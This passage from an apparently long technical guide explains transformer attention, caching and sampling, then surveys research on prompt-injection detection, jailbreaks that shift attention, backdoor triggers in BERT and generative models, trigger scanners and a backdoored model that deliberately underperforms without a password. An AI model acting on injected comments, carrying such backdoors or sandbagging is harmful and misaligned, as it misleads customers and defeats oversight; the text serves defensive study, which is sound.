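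Suppose the last position compares its query with three earlier keys, one each from the policy, the customer's question and a comment, and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each value has two entries. The table shows what happens if the comment's author rewrites the comment so that its score rises to 2.

| Source | Value | Original score | Original weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
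| Policy | (4, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Question | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Comment | (-4, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.42 |

The head's output changes from about (2.30, 0.49) to (0, 0.31). The policy's key, value and score are unchanged, but the comment's contribution now cancels out the policy's. Because the weights add up to 1, an attacker can weaken the policy's influence without changing the policy.

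Prompt length has a similar effect. In a prompt of 1,100 tokens, a token with a score of 2 gets less than 1% of the weight if all the others have a score of 0. It needs a score of about 7 to get half.

### Heads and the residual stream

A single head produces one weighted average per position, which would blur together different kinds of information, so an attention layer uses several heads that can draw on different positions at once. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and Qwen3.8-27B has 24 in each full-attention layer. Each of those 24 heads outputs 256 numbers per position, for a total of 6,144. Another trained table converts these into 5,120 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

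Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that this is equivalent to each head working alone and adding its own result. In their analysis, a head's queries and keys determine which positions it copies from, while its values and output table determine what it copies. A high attention weight therefore doesn't prove that a token had much influence, since its value may be close to zero.

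Information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so later layers can use what earlier ones produced. For example, Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads" in small models, which continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. These heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

The residual stream also makes it hard to trace information back to its source. If an early layer copies part of a comment into the position of the customer's question mark, a later head can read it from there. That head's attention weights would point to the question mark, not the comment.

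### Feed-forward networks and experts

In Qwen3.8-27B, the feed-forward network expands each position's 5,120 numbers to 17,408, applies a function that is not a simple weighted sum, and reduces the result back to 5,120. If each layer's network uses three tables of weights, as in many open models, these networks together contain about 17 billion of the model's 27.8 billion parameters.

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so it uses all of its layers' parameters for every token. Many larger models instead use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts and picks a few for each token, and the model combines their outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion for any one token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company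 Moonshot AI, picks 16 of its 896 routed experts and always adds two shared ones, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The router normally scores experts using the current vector, so routing depends on the text. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, however, the choice of experts depends only on the token ID. Splitting a word into different tokens therefore sends it to different experts in those layers, even before attention has had much effect.

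### Putting position into queries and keys

In the attention formula, only the mask depends on word order, so the same key would get the same score one token away or a thousand tokens away. The original transformer solved this by adding a pattern of waves to the input vectors. Most current models use rotary encoding, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced.

Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so the tokens' positions affect it only through how far apart the tokens are.

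For example, suppose a query and a key both start as (1, 0) and turn by 30 degrees per token. At positions 5 and 3, they have turned by 150 and 90 degrees. The angle between them is 60 degrees, so their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is still 0.5. If $R^i$ is the rotation for position $i$ and $\top$ marks the vector written as a row, the general rule is

$$(R^i q_i)^\top (R^j k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

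The pairs turn at different speeds. Pair $m$ turns by $\theta^{-2(m-1)/r}$ radians per token, where $r$ is the number of rotated entries and $\theta$ is a constant called the base. The fastest pair always turns by 1 radian per token, or about 57 degrees. Qwen rotates only 64 of the 256 entries in each head, and its published settings use a base of 10 million. With these settings, the slowest pair turns by about 2.5 degrees over the full 262,144-token context, so position hardly affects it.

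Su and colleagues listed weaker connections between distant tokens as one advantage of their method. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) disputes that this weakening is why the method works. It proves that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest weight at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. The weakening appears when the query and key already point the same way, which is uncommon in practice.

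Barbero and colleagues also examined Google's Gemma 7B. A few heads used the fast pairs to attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token. Most heads relied on the slow pairs, which the researchers think carry meaning. The shop therefore can't assume the model will ignore a comment just because it is far from the question.

Standard rotary encoding affects only the attention weights, as *RoVE* (2026) points out. It adds no information about a token's distance to the value that a head copies from that token.

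### Attention sinks

A head may have nothing useful to copy at some positions, but its weights must still add up to 1. Many models learn to put the unneeded weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered the effect while trying to save memory. They gave Llama-2-13B a 65,000-token book but let it attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose to 5,158, which means its predictions were useless. When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

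The softmax formula explains the failure. If the first token has 90% of the weight and the software deletes it, the other weights become ten times as large, and the head adds a large amount of irrelevant information. Xiao and colleagues think early tokens become sinks because every later position can attend to them. The damage varied between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18 without its first tokens. Keeping the sinks doesn't help a model recall text the software has dropped.

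Another solution is to let a head produce nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters the attention layer, $W_g$ is a trained table, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. When the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

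In a 15-billion-parameter model, gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate that could not go below 0.5 left the share at 45.1%, which supports the idea that heads use sinks when they can't switch themselves off. The gated model also scored about 2 points higher on a test of general knowledge, and the gates added less than 2% to its running time.

Qiu and colleagues then extended the models' context length from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal (79.77 and 79.50). The researchers suggest that sinks adapt badly when the position encoding changes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

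Qwen3.8-27B uses gated attention in its 16 full-attention layers, so a test that looks for the sink pattern seen in Llama-2 may not work on it. DeepSeek-V4 instead adds a trained constant to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights can add up to less than 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a constant of $e^2$, the weights are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Raising one score still lowers the other weights.

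### The key-value cache

The key-value cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the model uses with each new token's query. They never change, because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, so the server computes only the new token's keys and values in each round. It doesn't need to store old queries.

For a model with full attention in $L$ layers, $h$ key-value heads per layer, $d$ entries per head, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens, the size of the cache in bytes is

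$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \times T$$

The factor of 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value. Qwen3.8-27B has 16 such layers, 4 key-value heads and 256 entries per head. With 2 bytes per number, each token takes 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB. The shop's prompt of 1,100 tokens takes about 69 MiB, and a full context of 262,144 tokens takes 16 GiB. Each simultaneous conversation needs its own space, except for any beginning it shares with others.

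If all 64 layers used full attention, the full context would take 64 GiB of memory. If each of the 24 query heads also had its own keys and values, it would take 384 GiB, several times as much as the model's parameters. Much of the recent work on attention aims to reduce this memory use.

### Cheaper kinds of attention

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The shop's model has 24 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so six query heads share each set. Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. Sliding-window attention keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens.

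Linear attention keeps its running summary in a table of fixed size, the state, and updates it as each token arrives. In the 48 Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.8-27B, the new state is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The model first multiplies the old state $S_{t-1}$ by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, so old information fades. It then looks up what the state holds for the new key $k_t$, compares this with the new value $v_t$, and adds a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference to the state. To read from the state, it multiplies the state by a query.

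Suppose the state links a key for "return period" to the value 30, and a comment produces the same key with the value 60. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$, the stored value becomes 45. Full attention could also average the two numbers, but both would remain in the cache, where another head could still separate them. Real keys and values are long vectors, and different passages seldom produce exactly the same key, so the interference is usually weaker.

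The states in all 48 layers take about 72 MiB at 2 bytes per number, calculated the same way as for the cache. That is slightly more than the cache for the kettle question, but it doesn't grow with the conversation.

| Kind of attention | What the server stores | Growth with longer text | Access to an early detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | Two vectors per head and token | Fastest | Direct |
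| Grouped-query | Two vectors per group of heads and token | Slower | Direct |
| Latent | One compressed vector per token | Slower | Direct, through the compressed vector |
| Sliding-window | Recent keys and values | Stops when the window is full | Only if other positions or layers passed it on |
| Linear | One fixed table per head | None | Approximate, and later text can overwrite it |

Most models that use linear or sliding-window attention therefore keep some full-attention layers. *LLM Architecture Evolution*, a 2025 overview by jianyuh, lists five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer in Gemma 3. It says MiniMax-M2's developers returned to full attention after using linear attention in an earlier model.

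### What open models use in 2026

The original design, in which every head has its own keys and values, is now rare. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 101 open models, including some older ones, and only three mainly use this design. Grouped-query attention or a close relative appears in 65, while 27 mix sliding-window and global layers, 24 use latent attention, and 15 combine linear attention with another kind. A model can be in more than one group.

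The table covers five models from 2026. The details come from Qwen's model card, SemiAnalysis, cloud provider Vultr's description of Qwen3.8 Flash Next, and DeepSeek's technical reports, including *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Attention | Feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, 16 gated grouped-query layers | Dense |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention | 10 of 512 routed experts, plus 1 shared |
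| Kimi K3 | 69 linear layers, 24 gated latent layers | 16 of 896 routed experts, plus 2 shared |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Two kinds of compressed attention, both with a sliding window | Experts; 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters active |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 sliding-window layers, 38 compressed sparse layers | Experts |

Kimi K3's linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each row of the state its own fading factor, whereas Gated DeltaNet uses one factor per head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The model it describes has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full-attention layer, the same ratio of linear to full-attention layers as Qwen3.8-27B.

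DeepSeek-V4 reduces the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. In some layers, a small scoring component called an indexer then selects a limited number of merged entries, and the main attention step skips the rest. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common grouped-query design. But an entry that the indexer leaves out gets no weight in that layer, so other text could displace a passage from the policy before softmax is applied.

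### Why attention doesn't separate trusted text from untrusted text

The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. A head applies the same tables to the shop's rules, the policy, the comments and the question. The causal mask is the only fixed limit on which positions a standard head can use, and it depends only on token order. Softmax gives every permitted position a weight above zero, so a comment with a low score contributes less but is not blocked.

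Control tokens, ISE and ASIDE supply some information for telling sources apart, but the heads have to learn to use it. The success of forged boundaries shows that they don't always do so.

A stricter mask that keeps the reply from attending to the comments would not be enough on its own, because the customer's question comes after the comments and its vectors may already contain information from them. The developer would have to mask the comments from every later position and also keep them out of the running state in Qwen's 48 linear layers. The comments could then not affect the answer, so there would be no reason to include them. The shop can get the same result more easily by removing them from the help page before its software builds the prompt.

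## When attention is drawn to the wrong place

Because attention weights add up to 1, a stranger's comment under the help page can take attention from the customer's question. A customer can also surround a harmful request with words that draw attention away from it, which makes a refusal less likely. Both people are text attackers who target an unmodified model.

A backdoor trigger can also capture attention, but only if a file attacker or someone who poisoned the training data has altered the model first. Any text attacker who knows the trigger can then use it. The shop can delete a bad comment, but it has to repair or replace a backdoored model.

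### Detecting injected instructions

When a document contains an instruction aimed at the model, some heads attend less to the original task and more to the document. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to build a detector. The detector adds up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt, where the reply starts, to the original instruction.

Only a few heads show the effect clearly. To find them, Hung and colleagues told each model to say a random word and added one of 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4. They then repeated the test with a simple injected instruction at the end of each sentence. They selected a head if

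$$\mu_n - k\sigma_n > \mu_a + k\sigma_a$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction in normal prompts, $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the same figures under attack, and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention in normal prompts and 40% under attack, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both cases. Four standard deviations are 8 points, so the detector uses this head because 60 - 8 is more than 40 + 8. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the detector would not use the head, because 60 - 12 is less than 40 + 12.

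In Llama-3-8B, three of the 1,024 heads met this condition. The detector averages their attention to the instruction and raises an alarm if this average, called the focus score, is too low. Averaging over all the heads instead reduced the AUC on one benchmark from 0.986 to 0.821.

Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Two text classifiers trained to detect injections were less consistent. One scored 0.69 and 0.90 on the two benchmarks, and the other 0.97 and 0.75. Attention Tracker also doesn't need a second run of the model.

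### Later tests on longer prompts

Hung and colleagues reported that the selected heads worked across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this claim on the same five models with emails and tool results. They also built an alternative called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight:

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_n}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

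The means and standard deviations now describe the instruction's share of the attention that head $h$ gives to the instruction and the data together. AttnDA multiplies each head's share by that head's weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests an attack. The full method also adds a small correction to keep the weights stable. The table shows the average AUC.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, original head selection | Attention Tracker, heads selected on this benchmark | AttnDA, trained on this benchmark |
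|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short messages) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (long tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original detector, Attention Tracker, did little better than guessing. One reason is that many heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention under attack instead of a smaller one. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads did this. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads, while AttnDA can use them.

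AttnDA needs training examples that resemble the prompts it will check. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other three benchmarks, its AUC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. The AgentDojo results also come from 51 samples. The 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and doesn't include the uncertainty from the small training set.

The shop would have to test either detector on its own prompts. The 16 full-attention layers of Qwen3.8-27B have 384 heads that a detector could use, and because of the layers' gates, a large attention weight may have little effect. Both detectors measure attention before the first output token, but the shop's model may then write hundreds of tokens of reasoning, during which an injected instruction could gain influence without affecting the focus score.

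Memory is a smaller problem. Kawasaki and Lee's code stored the attention weights from every position, which raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for a 2,048-token prompt. The detectors need only the weights from the last position. For the shop's 1,100-token prompt, those would take less than 1 MB, compared with about 930 MB for the weights from every position.

### Attention slipping

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request loses in the process. For each head, they calculated

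$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the added text}}{\text{attention to the request on its own}}$$

A rate of 0.5 means that the head gives the request half as much attention as it did without the added text.

An automated attack optimised 60 tokens added to each of 100 harmful requests. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The rate also fell in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding any text takes some attention from the request, which could explain why the rate started at 0.8 instead of 1. The later fall must have come from the choice of tokens, because their number stayed the same.

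Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of jailbreak. They replaced part of the text around the request in finished prompts with a neutral placeholder. When they replaced less of it, the attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention.

This doesn't prove that the loss of attention causes the model to comply. The added text might weaken the refusal in another way and attract attention as a side effect. To intervene directly, Hu and colleagues designed a defence called Attention Sharpening. It divides the attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before applying softmax, which increases the differences between the weights. If $s_j$ is the score of prompt token $j$ and $A$ is the total attention that the prompt normally receives, its new weight is

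$$a_j' = A\,\frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/T}}$$

For example, if $A$ is 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on jailbreak prompts that had all worked on the undefended models. The table shows averages for four models. Reply quality is how often a judge model preferred the four models' replies to ordinary requests over an older model's.

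| | No defence | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 100% | 51% | 48% | 29% |
| Reply quality | 83.2% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 66.1% |
| Extra computation | None | None | One gradient calculation | 20 runs instead of one |

Attention Sharpening was about as effective as Token Highlighter and required less computation, but half of the attacks still worked. Its success varied widely by model, with attacks succeeding 75% of the time on Mistral-7B and 28% on Gemma2-9B.

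The defence is a weak test of the causal claim because it strengthens whichever text already has the highest score, which may be the attacker's. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model may then lose track of the harmful request and answer off topic, which also counts as a failed attack. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that the request regained attention.

More generally, attackers who optimise their text against attention have beaten some trained defences.

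### Triggers in backdoored BERT models

Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes how triggers capture attention in backdoored versions of BERT. In a film review, one head normally attended to "brilliant", but it attended to the trigger word instead when the review contained one. Other heads shifted to the trigger from punctuation-like separator tokens or from less meaningful words. Their attention also became more concentrated (lower entropy).

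When Lyu then removed the affected heads, the classifiers labelled more of the triggered texts correctly. This suggests that those heads helped produce the wrong label.

An attacker who controls training can also shape the attention pattern. Lyu made several existing backdoor attacks more effective by adding a term to the training objective that rewards chosen heads for attending to the trigger. Neither the average entropy across all heads nor the attention given to special tokens readily exposed the altered models. A defender who checks only averages could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on a few heads.

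### Triggers that switch the language

Generative models are harder to analyse because a trigger can affect a whole reply. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberately harmless case. The developers of the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, planted triggers during pre-training. After a particular three-word Latin phrase, the models continue English text in French or German.

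Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces one part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. They gave the model a fake trigger of the same length, then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. The effect of the head is

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, replaced output}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

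Here $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. If the replacement raises that token's probability from 1% to 8%, $\Delta$ is about 2.1. A large $\Delta$ shows that the head carries information that helps switch the language.

A similar experiment on whole layers showed that the trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, or roughly layers 3 to 8 in a 32-layer model.

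The researchers then compared the ten heads that responded most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the earlier text was really in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would have an index below 0.01.

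The backdoor therefore seems to reuse parts of the model that normally handle language, and a search for unusual components might miss it. Removing those parts could also damage normal behaviour. When Lasnier and colleagues removed heads shared by the two lists, the models became worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, possibly because those models had seen so much French in training.

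### The Trigger in the Haystack

Lasnier and colleagues knew the trigger they were studying, but a shop that downloads a model doesn't. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft for this situation. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out examples from its training, including poisoned ones.
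2. Group similar texts and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers, place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and score how the model reacts. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test those ten on more prompts and compare the replies with normal ones. Flag the model if a candidate changes its behaviour enough.

In the third step, the score combines three signs of a trigger:

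$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. The second mainly measures the entropy of the reply, which falls when a trigger forces the model towards one answer. The third measures how probable the model's normal reply remains. The factors $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms, and a low total is suspicious.

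The attention term rewards the opposite of the pattern in Lyu's BERT models. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens hardly attended to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was clearest when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, which doesn't depend on the prompt. A monitor that checks only for prompt tokens attending strongly to one word would miss this pattern.

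The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In most of its failures, the scanner either didn't isolate the trigger in the second step or ranked it too low in the third.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

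Users of the scanner don't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance, but its settings reflect the two behaviours in the study. The attention term has a factor of 0.2 for fixed replies and 0.6 for insecure code, and the final step uses a different test for each. A shop worried about false refund promises would need to design another test. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, about half as many as the shop's.

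### When the model doesn't leak its trigger

The first step fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of them. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model and task.

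The training data may explain much of this difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the same trigger string in half of their training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues used triggers based on meaning, such as an obsession with a fictional series, in only about 5% of theirs. Their model therefore had fewer poisoned examples to memorise and no fixed string to repeat. The result casts doubt on the first step for backdoors of this kind.

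Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few of these prompts should involve the hidden behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn it. They then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for topics where the vectors still differ.

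One suspect model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the user supplied a password. Multiple-choice prompts scored more than 11 standard deviations above the average topic. The method identifies suspicious topics but does not recover the exact trigger. Some differences may have innocent explanations, because two developers can train their models to handle the same sensitive topic differently.

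Other attempts have had mixed results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a benchmark and reports that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and the search often found ordinary jailbreaks instead. Already knowing what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

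### Does attention cause the reply?

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a token had much influence. Researchers were arguing about how to interpret attention before chatbots became common. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined text classifiers that combined attention with an older kind of neural network. It found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that they could be replaced with very different weights while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

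Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each example while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which didn't show that a model could learn such misleading weights through training. They also showed that the original weights contained useful information, because they could help a simpler model make predictions. Whether attention explains a prediction, they argued, depends on what someone means by an explanation. Neither paper settles how attention works in current language models, but both show why a monitor's designer should test what happens when the attention weights are changed.

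Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *LLM Forensics* on the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A feature might respond to French text, for example, or to the trigger.

They first looked for features that were active with the trigger but not in ordinary text or translation requests. They then tried to control the model by removing the features when the trigger was present and adding a feature when it was absent. The table shows two examples for French from layer 15 of the larger model. The F1 score combines missed triggers and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

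| | Features of the attention output | Features of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 score for detecting the trigger | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| French replies after adding a feature, without the trigger | 1% | 89% |
| French replies after removing features, with the trigger | No reduction | Fell from 82% to 3% |

Features of the attention output could therefore detect the trigger perfectly and still have almost no control over the reply. Features of the feed-forward network had the same limitation. Changes to the residual stream had more effect, probably because it contains the combined output of all earlier layers.

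Control over the residual stream was also incomplete, in that a behaviour can be much easier to stop than to start. Removing features at the same layer reduced German replies from 92% to zero, but adding a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time at any layer the researchers tested.

Attention can still matter to backdoors despite these results. Lasnier and colleagues replaced the output of individual heads in the same models, which changed the models' output. Antoun and colleagues edited only selected features at one layer, after earlier heads had gathered the trigger's tokens and passed the information on. Attention can help create a signal early in the model, and changing attention in a later layer is then too late to stop it.

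The last layer has the opposite problem. Its highest-scoring features mainly reflected that the model was about to write French, and adding or removing them had almost no effect on the language of the reply. A monitor there would detect a result of the backdoor but would not find a place to repair it.

### Alerting, locating and blocking

An attention monitor can justify an alert if it works on the shop's own prompts. Even a fairly accurate monitor would produce many false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations contain an injected instruction. If the monitor detects nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the shop gets nine correct alerts and about 500 false ones.

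The response to an alert should therefore use few resources and be harmless. The shop could remove the comments from the prompt and generate the answer again. A customer with an innocent question would wait a little longer but still get a reply.

If the assistant promises refunds at any time with the comments present, but gives the correct 30-day limit without them, the comments probably caused the error. The shop should run both versions a few times, since sampling can also change an answer. Attention weights can suggest which comment to remove first, but the changed answer is stronger evidence. Kawasaki and Lee describe MELON, a similar check for models that use tools. It hides the user's request and runs the step again. If the model still makes the same tool call, an injected instruction is the likely cause.

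The trigger scanner uses attention in the same way. Attention helps choose the ten candidates, and the last step tests whether they change the model's behaviour. If one does, the shop has good reason to stop using the model, even if nobody can explain which heads are responsible.

Attention alone is a poor reason to block a reply. With the figures above, the shop would turn away about 55 innocent customers for every attack it stopped. The shop should instead check the reply itself, for example by comparing any return period in it with the one in the official policy.

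## Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the model has a single vector for the next token's position and 248,320 candidate tokens to choose from. Ordinary software then chooses one, using settings that the shop controls. These settings affect how often the assistant answers incorrectly, whether it stops generating text, and whether a repeated test gives the same result.

### From the last vector to probabilities

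The logit of token $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the rescaled last vector and $w_i$ is the token's row in E_out. The software divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, $T$, before it applies softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature increases the differences between logits, which makes the top token more likely, while a higher one evens out the probabilities.

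For example, suppose that $h$ is (2, 1) and only four tokens could start the answer to the kettle question.

| Token | Row in E_out | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Sorry | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Yes | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Kettles | (-0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

If the shop's limit is 30 days, "Yes" is wrong. With the same model and prompt, the assistant would start with "Yes" about once in 63 replies at temperature 0.5, once in 11 at temperature 1 and once in 6 at temperature 2.

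### Greedy choice and sampling rules

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Most software does this when the temperature is 0, since the logits can't be divided by zero. Greedy decoding suits short factual answers and makes tests easier to repeat. But taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable reply. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.3, which gives the pair a probability of 0.18. Greedy decoding would pick "No" even if another first token had a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9, which would give that pair 0.36.

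Sampling gives more varied text, but it also gives every bad token a chance. Suppose 248,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in 100 million. Together they have about 0.25%, so a reply of 200 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one of them. Most services therefore discard unlikely tokens before sampling, using one or more of these rules:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
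- Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share $P$.
- Min-p keeps every token with $p_i \ge m \cdot p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability and $m$ is a chosen fraction.

The software then divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. At temperature 1, the rules have these effects on the example:

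| Rule | Tokens kept | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k with $k = 2$ | No, Sorry | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Top-p with $P = 0.9$ | No, Sorry, Yes | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Min-p with $m = 0.2$ | No, Sorry | 0.73, 0.27 |

Top-k is simple, but it keeps the same number of tokens whether one token is almost certain or hundreds are good options. Top-p keeps fewer tokens when a few hold most of the probability, but it can keep many unlikely tokens when their combined probability is large. Suppose three good tokens have 20% each and 4,000 poor ones have 0.01% each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps 3,000 of the poor tokens to reach its target, while min-p at 0.1 drops everything below 2% and keeps only the three good ones. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures.

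If the software applies the temperature before top-p, the temperature affects how many tokens top-p keeps. With $P = 0.9$, top-p keeps two tokens at temperature 0.5, three at temperature 1 and all four at temperature 2. Many publishers ship default settings in a file next to the weights. A file attacker could change those defaults and make the assistant less reliable, so the shop should include that file in its hash check.

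### How a reply ends

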